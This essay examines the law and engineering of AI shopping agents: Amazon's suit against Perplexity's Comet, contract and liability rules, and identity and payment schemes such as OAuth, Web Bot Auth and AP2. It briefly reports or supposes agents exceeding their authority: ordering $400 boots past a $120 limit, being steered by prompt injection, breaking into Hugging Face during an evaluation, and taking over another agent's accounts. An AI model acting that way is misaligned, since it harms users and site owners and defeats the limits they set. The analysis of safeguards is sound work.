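According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the dispute began in November 2024, when Amazon objected to "Buy with Pro", an earlier Perplexity product that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that customers had difficulty returning products through these accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop.

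Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can search Amazon's store and make purchases from inside a customer's account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identifiable. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

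Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which allows both prosecutions and civil suits. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or in excess of it, that Perplexity obtained information as a result, and that Amazon lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute.

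On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the platform. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems, but the appeals court put it on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

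### Two precedents, a bank and a police database

The two-permission view comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought a person's social networks together. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, and it used those accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's network address, but Power Ventures switched addresses to keep going. The court held that after the letter, the users' permission was no longer enough. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which may refuse entry despite the friend's permission.

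In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court read the CFAA more narrowly. A police sergeant in Georgia had used a valid login to search a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because the sergeant had access to the database, even though the reason for the search was improper. The test is whether a person has access to a system, or to part of it, which the Court described as whether the gates are up or down.

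At the June 2026 hearing in Amazon's case, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That analogy would have made the case look much like *Power Ventures*. According to Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

### Why the user made the access

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning had five steps:

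1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which covers people and companies. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
2. Accessing a computer means entering it, or entering a particular part of it. The court took this from *Van Buren*.
3. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
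4. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
5. The user therefore made the access, with the Assistant's help.

According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the key difference from *Power Ventures* was that Perplexity's users, not the company, were accessing the site.

The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading against Perplexity could have exposed its customers to prosecution for helping it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent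 technology".

The fourth step seems the most open to challenge. Calling the Assistant a tool rules out the agent as the actor, but doesn't settle whose tool it is. The user chose the goal, and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the court acknowledged that the Assistant relies on both. The court then decided the question largely by which computer had contacted Amazon. It treated Perplexity much like someone who gives a shopper directions by phone without entering the shop. Amazon argued that Perplexity does more than give directions, because its servers control how the Assistant moves through the site.

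California's statute should have been harder for Perplexity to defend against, because it defines access to include causing input to a computer, which a company arguably does when its servers determine each click. The court accepted that this definition was broader but held that liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user.

The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one who accesses a site. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, because without access the question did not arise. They also left tort claims open, and judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far.

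### The same errand on three kinds of agent

Suppose the user's browser assistant logs in to the shop with the user's password and buys size 9 running shoes while the user watches. This closely resembles Comet. The user is the one accessing the shop, but could still be liable for doing so. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. *Van Buren* makes such claims difficult, because a customer with a valid password has access. However, the Supreme Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can deny access or whether a contract can too, so the risk to users is small but not zero.

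The third step of the court's reasoning no longer holds if the browser runs on the developer's servers, as it did with OpenAI's early agent Operator. The user gives the same instruction and the same shoes arrive, but the developer's computer contacts the shop, so the facts look much more like *Power Ventures*. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

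The developer could still argue that the user is the one accessing the shop. Goldman points to *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder that ran on a cable company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A court could treat a hosted browser the same way, but copying a programme is different from entering someone else's computer. If the developer accesses the shop, its position would be much worse after a cease-and-desist letter.

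It is a little odd that the ruling depends so much on where the browser runs. The location doesn't affect who wanted the shoes, who picked them or how much strain the visit put on the shop. A developer may even find a hosted agent easier to monitor and stop, but the ruling gives developers a reason to keep the browser on the customer's machine.

The hardest case is a standing agent. A user asks it to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and three weeks later it finds them at a shop the user has never heard of. If the program runs on the user's own computer, the user is still the most plausible person to have accessed the shop's system, since the delay doesn't make the program a person. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and it is unclear whether a general instruction to buy shoes shows intent to access that particular shop's system. The shop may have banned agents in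 the meantime, or the developer may have replaced the model with one that searches more aggressively. A court could find that the user didn't intend the access, that the developer didn't make it, and that the agent is not a person, which would leave nobody liable under the CFAA. If the agent runs on the developer's servers so that it can keep working while the user's computer is off, the problems with hosted browsers apply too.

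### Amazon turns to its terms of service

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the request on September 10, and the case continued in the trial court.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the August decision depended on a particular account of what those servers do.

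Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse and maintains that the agent can't see passwords.

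In a footnote, the August opinion preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms. These give Amazon less legal leverage than the CFAA because the customer is the one who accepted them, and few shops want to sue their customers. Amazon would also struggle to show much loss from a completed sale, though it does object that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. In practice, the terms mostly give a shop grounds to close an account or block an agent. Claims against the developer need another basis. WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and tortious interference, which here could mean inducing customers to break their contracts with the shop.

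After the August decision, hacking law no longer supports the two-permission rule that Pattison and colleagues saw taking shape in this lawsuit, at least for agents built like Comet. A shop can still try to impose the rule by contract. Goldman worries that ordinary people would then have to check for permission at every site they visit. This would be harder for someone whose agent compares prices at thirty shops, because the user may never see any of the shops' terms.

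### Contracts that no person reads

Contract law adapted to software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing each step.

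Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they agreed to. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. E-SIGN prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The standing agent that buys shoes three weeks later can therefore commit its user to pay, even though it is much less clear who accessed the shop's system.

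UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as automated ordering systems, but their official comments anticipated software that could learn from experience and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and make whoever uses it responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit used the same idea in August, but in contract law it usually works against the user.

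Suppose the agent ignores the $120 limit and orders $400 boots. A court would probably hold the user to the purchase, because the shop could not have known about the limit and the order came from the user's account with the user's card. If a human assistant had done this without authority, the shop might have had a claim against the assistant, but a program can't pay damages.

The same rule may bind the user to the shop's terms. An agent that ticks "I agree" could commit its user to a clause forbidding the use of agents, then breach that clause by continuing to use the site.

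### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10 of UETA also covers mistakes. A person who wants one pair of shoes but types 11 into a shop's automated order form can cancel if the form gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also tell the shop promptly after discovering the mistake, return the shoes or follow the shop's reasonable instructions, and not have used the shoes. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

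The rule fits AI agents badly. It covers an error "made by the individual", but if the user asked for one pair and the agent ordered 11, the agent made the error. A court might attribute the mistake to the user along with the order, but the wording does not require that. The shop can also defeat the claim by showing a confirmation page. The page is meant to protect buyers by giving them a chance to notice the 11, but an agent may click through it in a second without the user ever seeing it.

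A tool call could produce the opposite result. If a shop accepts an order through a single call with no confirmation step, it has offered no chance to correct mistakes, and the user's claim is stronger if the agent's mistake counts as the user's. Shops that build agent interfaces therefore have a legal reason to include a confirmation step, as well as practical ones.

E-SIGN has no equivalent rule. Where section 10 does not apply, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom releases someone from a contract over an error the other side had no reason to notice. When both sides use software, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew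 and intended, because the program could only do what its code specified, and it upheld the trades. That approach is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write its responses in advance and may know nothing about the purchase.

### Who pays for wrong information?

The shop's software can also cause a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not grant the discount after travel, as another page on the site explained. The airline refused him the discount and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers.

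British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

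The decision binds no other court, and it concerned what a company's chatbot told a customer, not what a customer's agent did. Still, it suggests that if the shop's chatbot promises free returns during the shoe errand, the shop shouldn't be able to blame the chatbot later.

The result may be less clear if another AI agent reads the promise. Moffatt won partly because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. An agent can read both the chatbot's answer and the returns policy within seconds, so a shop could argue that relying on the wrong one was unreasonable. Accepting that argument would give people who shop through agents less protection than those who shop for themselves.

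### California's claim against a developer

Some losses involve no customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

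Perplexity could point to a customer who had started the task on a home computer. OpenAI has no comparable user, because its agents were taking part in an evaluation. California's allegation also concerns what OpenAI should have expected and prevented, so the state doesn't need to show that an agent intended anything. The claim is unproven, but this approach suits autonomous agents better than the CFAA's focus on who intentionally entered a computer.

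### Different answers in Europe and Britain

British hacking law might have been less favourable to Perplexity. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to data on any computer, or to enable such access, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The computer made to perform the function could be the customer's own, so the Act applies more easily to a company whose servers direct a customer's browser, even if those servers never contact the shop. The main issue would then be whether the customer's permission makes the access authorised.

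The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right only where the offender infringes a security measure. An agent that logs in with its user's password might not infringe such a measure, but one that evades a block might.

A user whose AI agent buys the wrong pair of shoes online can usually return them under European consumer law. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the UK has a similar rule. The right applies whether the user or the agent made the mistake, although the user may have to pay for return postage. US federal law gives online shoppers no comparable general right.

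But the same directive shows that consumer law can be closely tied to web pages designed for people. If a shop uses an order button, it must label the button with words such as "order with obligation to pay", or the customer is not bound by the order. The label is meant to make a person stop and think before buying. When an agent presses the button, the shop has complied with the rule even though the person it protects may not have seen the label.

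The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, such as $400 that an agent wastes on boots. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

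In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that autonomous AI systems could cause harm for which no person is liable. It raises the possibility of granting some AI systems legal personality, a potentially radical response, but does not recommend it. Legal personality would let an injured person sue the system itself, but the claim would be worth little unless the system had money or insurance.

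## Agent identity and delegated authority

Anyone trying to recover a loss from an agent's mistaken order first has to establish which agent placed the order and who authorised it. It is often impossible to tell either from a shop's records, because many agents log in as their users.

### What a borrowed login loses

Identification establishes which agent is making a request, and authentication proves that it is that agent. Authorisation determines what the agent may do. Attribution traces an action to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation answerable for it. People often confuse these, for instance by calling an agent "verified" without saying what was verified. An agent that has proved its identity may still have no permission to buy anything.

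The simplest way to let an agent shop is to give it the user's password, which works badly on all four counts.

| | With the user's login | With a credential of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: which agent? | The shop sees only the customer | The shop sees a particular agent |
| Authentication: what proves it? | A password that works for anyone who has it | A key or token issued to that agent |
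| Authorisation: what may it do? | Everything the customer may do | For example, order one pair of shoes for up to $120 |
| Attribution: who answers for it? | The customer, whoever really acted | The customer, through a recorded grant that names the agent |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the agency's cybersecurity blog, reports that giving agents personal and work logins has quickly become common. Its main objection concerns accountability. If the agent orders $400 boots, the shop's log shows that the customer ordered them, and the customer can't easily prove otherwise. The shop is also at risk, because a customer who did order the boots can blame an agent. Both have lost non-repudiation, security engineers' term for evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having approved a transaction.

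The agent also gets powers the errand doesn't require. With the customer's login, it can usually read old orders, change the delivery address and pay with any saved card. The $120 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, so a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake can lead the agent to exceed it.

Stopping the agent is also awkward. The user has to change the password, which may sign out their own phone and anyone else who shares the account. If the shop can't tell the agent from the user, it can only suspend the account, which locks out both.

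Companies often instead give an agent an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests. This at least separates the agent from the person. But anyone who copies the key can use it, and NIST warns that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth is the web's usual way to give a program access without giving it a password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of someone who wants an online calendar to read their itinerary from an airline. In a typical version, it works like this:

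1. The calendar service sends the user to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, known as scopes.
2. The user logs in there and approves the list. The calendar service never sees the password.
3. The airline issues the calendar service an access token, a string that stands for the approved permissions.
4. The calendar service sends the token with each request, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers what the service is asking for.
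5. The user can later cancel the calendar's access and keep the same password.

An AI agent can take the calendar's place. MCP already uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

OAuth needs a human at a browser for the second step, but not for what follows. South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user had gone offline. A standing agent with a token for one shop can therefore buy shoes there while its user is asleep. If it finds a better price at a shop the user has never visited, it has no token for that shop, and the user has to log in and approve one. South and colleagues compare this to setting up a new email program, which means logging in to one service after another.

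Scopes can also be too coarse. Permission to "place orders" may put no limit on their number or price. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows finer permissions, which could limit an agent to one order of up to $120.

Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so a thief can use a stolen one. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a cryptographic key that the thief would also need. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

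### A credential that names user, agent and scope

A shop can't tell from an ordinary OAuth token that the program using it is an AI agent, or what the user asked the agent to do. South and colleagues propose "authenticated delegation", which would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has granted it the necessary permissions.

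Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for logging in. The user logs in to an identity provider (a company such as Google that vouches for people's accounts), registers the agent there, and issues it a delegation. The agent can then present three tokens:

- **A user ID token**, the same kind that people already use to log in to one site with an account from another.
- **An agent ID token**, with an identifier for the agent and, optionally, information about its abilities and limitations.
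- **A delegation token**, which the user signs. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, and specifies when the delegation expires or how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. It can also contain the agent's goal and the limits on its authority.

The shop checks the signature, confirms that the three tokens belong together, and compares the order with the limits. If the agent tries to buy $400 boots, the shop can refuse. If the sale goes through, the credential might change who bears the loss, because the shop could no longer claim it didn't know about the $120 limit.

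Information about an agent's limitations can matter as much as information about its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and bases its diagnosis on the remaining information. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

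The hardest part is turning a user's wishes into limits that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate those wishes into exact rules for the user to check. In their example, the user writes that the agent may work in one project's folders but may not open financial folders, and the model produces a list of allowed and forbidden folders. These rules are safer than a plain instruction because the server enforces them, so a prompt injection may fool the agent without changing the rules.

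This works best for limits on resources, such as folders, accounts and money. A shop can easily reject a second pair of shoes or a price of $121, but it can't as easily check that the shoes suit the user's feet, so that choice still depends on the agent's judgement. Users may also miss subtle errors in a long list of rules. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

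### IDs for AI systems

Alan Chan, who co-wrote that proposal, had already worked on identification with other colleagues in the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*. It proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about it available to anyone who deals with it. A business might look up whether the system has a safety certification. After an accident, an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut the system down. The paper compares this to aviation, where an ID can identify a particular aircraft and also lead to information about others of the same model.

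Instance IDs are useful because a model's name doesn't distinguish between sessions, and millions of sessions may run on the same model, each with different instructions and a different user. In AISI's July incident, separate IDs could have revealed when later agents took over an earlier agent's accounts, provided the operator had attached the IDs to the agents' traffic so that the agents couldn't alter them.

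*Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking authority, describes such IDs as a way to link AI instances to accountable parties. An ID alone grants no permissions. In the scheme from South and colleagues, the ID would go in the agent ID token, and the delegation token would supply the authority.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a narrower scheme that lets a site recognise the software behind a request. Sites now rely mainly on user-agent strings, which anyone can copy, and network addresses, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that operators sign their agents' requests instead. The operator keeps a private key, which produces signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them.

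1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on its website, normally at a standard address.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs selected parts of the request with the private key. These must include either the shop's domain name or the full address of the page, along with the web address that leads to the operator's keys. The signature also covers its own creation and expiry times.
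3. The agent sends the request with three additional headers. They contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address for finding the keys.
4. The shop fetches the key file, unless it already has a current copy, and picks out the key that the request specifies.
5. The shop checks the signature and its expiry time, then applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

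The shop and the operator need no earlier relationship or shared secret. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because shops recognise it by the address where it publishes them.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request. It does not prove who operates the agent, but a shop that knows the address is on OpenAI's domain can reasonably conclude that OpenAI's agent sent the request.

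The signature also doesn't show what the agent intends or whether the user consented. The shop would receive an equally valid signature if the user had asked for running shoes, if the user had asked for nothing, or if a prompt injection had taken over the agent. Meunier and Major explicitly leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol.

If an agent signs only the shop's domain name and the key address, the signature isn't tied to a particular request. Anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. For example, a signature from a visit to a product page would also be valid on an order, though the copier would still need access to the customer's account. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours and encourage agents to sign more of each request.

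The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can delete it from the file, but shops may keep using their saved copies. The example file in the draft allows this for a day.

An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. They add that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading detection. The protocol therefore does little about the many agents with no documented practice of disclosing what they are.

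The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for the project on October 23, 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to send its main specifications to the IETF's steering group by the end of April 2026. It missed that date. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google published their proposal as a working group draft on September 1, when it was still with the group. Some agents sign their requests even without a finished standard, as ChatGPT Agent was already doing in 2025.

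### NIST's identity project

NIST is working on how organisations could combine standards like these. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until April 2. In the paper, the center asks, among other things, what information an agent's identity should include, how to revoke its keys, and how to give it only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The center also asks how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation in records that nobody can secretly change.

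The first stage of the project does not cover the shoe errand. Booth and colleagues limit that stage to uses inside organisations, where the same organisation may control the agent and many of the systems it accesses, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This is a sensible start, but it omits the harder case. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. It concludes that connecting an agent securely will also have to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

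*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for November, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and begun a series of posts. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. The next major step is a demonstration project at the NCCoE. The planned end product is a practice guide detailing working examples, so the project should mainly help organisations apply standards that other bodies write.

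The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI agent" where the concept paper used "AI agent". SI stands for "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use this term for AI but didn't change the legal definition. The page therefore still covers the same agents, including ordinary ones that manage calendars.

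### When an agent hires another agent

A user's shopping agent might delegate finding and ordering a pair of shoes to a second agent run by another company. If the first agent passes on the user's password, the order appears to the shop to come from the customer. An ordinary OAuth token is little better, since the second agent can use it too and the shop may not notice that it was passed on. Tying the token to the first agent's key would prevent this, but the second agent would then need its own credential.

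South and colleagues describe how limits set by a user could pass from one agent to the next. In their example, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and forwards a description of what the user has allowed. Bob replies with exact limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice approves them, and the system logs them. If Alice approves them, however, the two agents may have agreed on a misreading that no person has checked.

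Cryptography can prevent the second agent from receiving more authority than the first. If U is the set of actions the user has allowed, and A and B are the sets that the two agents receive, each grant must fit inside the one before it:

B ⊆ A ⊆ U

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent work, notes that a model may still choose the scope of each grant. The second agent might get permission to order any shoes under $120. That permission is within the limits but covers many pairs the user wouldn't want.

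The rule also fails to limit total spending. An agent with permission to make one purchase of up to $120 could hire two agents and give each the same permission. Neither has more authority than the first agent, but together they could spend $240. The protocol in *Provable Authority* addresses this by reserving the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to pay, are a related approach for purchases.

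Withdrawing authority is more complicated when several agents share a helper. VERA, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, represents delegations as a graph and lets a user cut a single link. The helper keeps its access as long as another independent chain of permission leads to it. For example, if a user's shopping agent and travel agent have both delegated to the same ordering agent, dismissing the shopping agent will not interrupt the holiday booking. But a user who thinks the ordering agent is dangerous would have to cut every link that leads to it.

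Web Bot Auth can record that two parties handled a request. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that uses a remote browser run by someone else. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The site can then verify that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. In the shoe errand, the shop might learn which two operators were involved, but not whether the user had agreed to the second one.

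### Privacy and gatekeeping

Better attribution can mean more surveillance. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider involved in every login could track a user's agents across services and build a profile of the user. If the provider gave each service a different pseudonym for the user, services would find it harder to compare records, but the provider might still be able to track the user.

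Verifiable Credentials, a standard format for signed claims, let the user or agent reveal only the claims a service needs and present them without going through a central provider each time. A shop could learn that the agent is allowed to spend $120 without learning the user's name. South and colleagues warn that revoking and renewing these credentials at scale would need more work, and they favour combining them with existing login systems.

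Web Bot Auth raises a different privacy problem. If every user's agent had its own permanent key, sites could use it to recognise the same person everywhere. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to individuals and prefer ones that represent a company or a role. A key shared by all of an operator's users protects their privacy, but a shop still needs a login or a delegation credential to tell a good customer's agent from a fraudster's.

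Some sites only want to keep automated traffic within limits and don't need to know who sends it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying each request to a specific sender. The IETF working group is taking the idea seriously, since the agenda for its July meeting gave the anonymous scheme and the signature scheme 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). Anonymity suits an agent that compares prices at thirty shops, but it is much less suitable for the purchase, because someone may later have to trace the order.

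The gatekeeping objection is that a few large companies could end up deciding which agents may use the web. Web Bot Auth avoids the most obvious version of this because anyone who can publish a key on a secure website can take part without a central registry's approval. Under its charter, the IETF working group also has to consider the burden on bots and websites and avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

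Even if a small developer signs every request correctly, shops may admit only agents they have heard of. If shops leave that decision to a traffic filter such as Cloudflare, the filter's list of approved agents could matter more than the open protocol. Meunier and Major's draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests worse, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. If most large sites began to demand signatures from automated visitors, developers would have little choice but to sign, and shops could block a competitor's agent more accurately than they can today.

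Identification therefore helps agents and their users most when sites offer something in return. South and colleagues suggest using robots.txt to direct agents to a separate part of a site, where they can present credentials and use an interface made for them. A shop could keep blocking scrapers while giving a customer's agent a dependable way to place an order. The shop would still decide which agents to accept, so a new developer would need a way to earn its trust, such as starting with a low spending limit that the shop raises after a record of successful orders.

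## How an agent is authorised to pay

A shop that accepts an agent's credentials still has to collect the money, usually by charging the user's card. Card payments are designed for a cardholder who looks at the basket, approves the price and can complain to the bank afterwards. New payment protocols for agents use signed records of what the user allowed, which are meant to make up for the cardholder's absence.

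### What a card payment assumes

When someone buys shoes online with a card and without an agent, the shop displays the shoes, the price and the delivery charge. The buyer confirms, and the shop's payment processor asks the issuer (the bank that provided the card) to approve the payment. The cardholder can later ask the issuer to reverse the payment, for example if the shoes never arrived or a thief used the card.

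An agent's mistake, such as buying the $400 boots, fits neither of these grounds. The boots arrive, there is no thief, and an ordinary card payment carries no record of the user's limit. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to share this information.

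### Strong customer authentication when the user is away

European law makes the user's absence a more immediate problem. As Ganado's *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* explains, EU rules require two or more independent factors, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, to verify a user's identity for online payments. The rules also tie each authentication to an amount and a payee, so approval for a €90 pair of shoes doesn't cover €300 boots from another shop.

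An agent that finds the right shoes at three in the morning may therefore have to wait for its user to wake up and approve the payment. Banks can skip this check for some payments, such as small or low-risk ones, but an agent can't count on that.

Subscriptions avoid this problem because they are merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). The customer authenticates once, and the shop then charges the card under their agreement. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that agents' purchases don't qualify under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. If a user tells an agent to buy shoes, the user has initiated the payment, not the merchant. An MIT also requires the customer to have given the merchant a mandate, but users usually give theirs to the agent. A 3-D Secure request can label such a purchase as an MIT, but the label only records how the sender describes the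 payment.

The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, adopted its position on the regulation on October 29, 2026, but the text is not yet law. Grabowski and Costea (2026) also conclude in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* that agent payments are not equivalent to merchant-initiated ones. They argue that existing law only partially addresses the risks of payment agents.

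According to Berryman, one remaining option is a standing mandate to the shop. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, similarly compares limits on an agent's spending to a direct-debit mandate in *Agentic Payments* (2026). But a direct-debit mandate names the company that will take the money. A user whose agent is comparing thirty shops doesn't yet know which company that will be, so they would have to set up a mandate with each shop in advance.

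### The roles and mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to give shops and payment firms the record they lack. Its first version, from 2025, mainly covered purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the work among five roles:

- **The shopping agent** finds the shoes, fills the basket and drafts the mandates.
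- **The merchant** signs the order it is offering and checks that the agent may buy it.
- **The credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token for the purchase.
- **The merchant payment processor** takes the payment after checking that the token belongs to this order.
- **The trusted surface** is a screen, for instance in a wallet app, that shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent.

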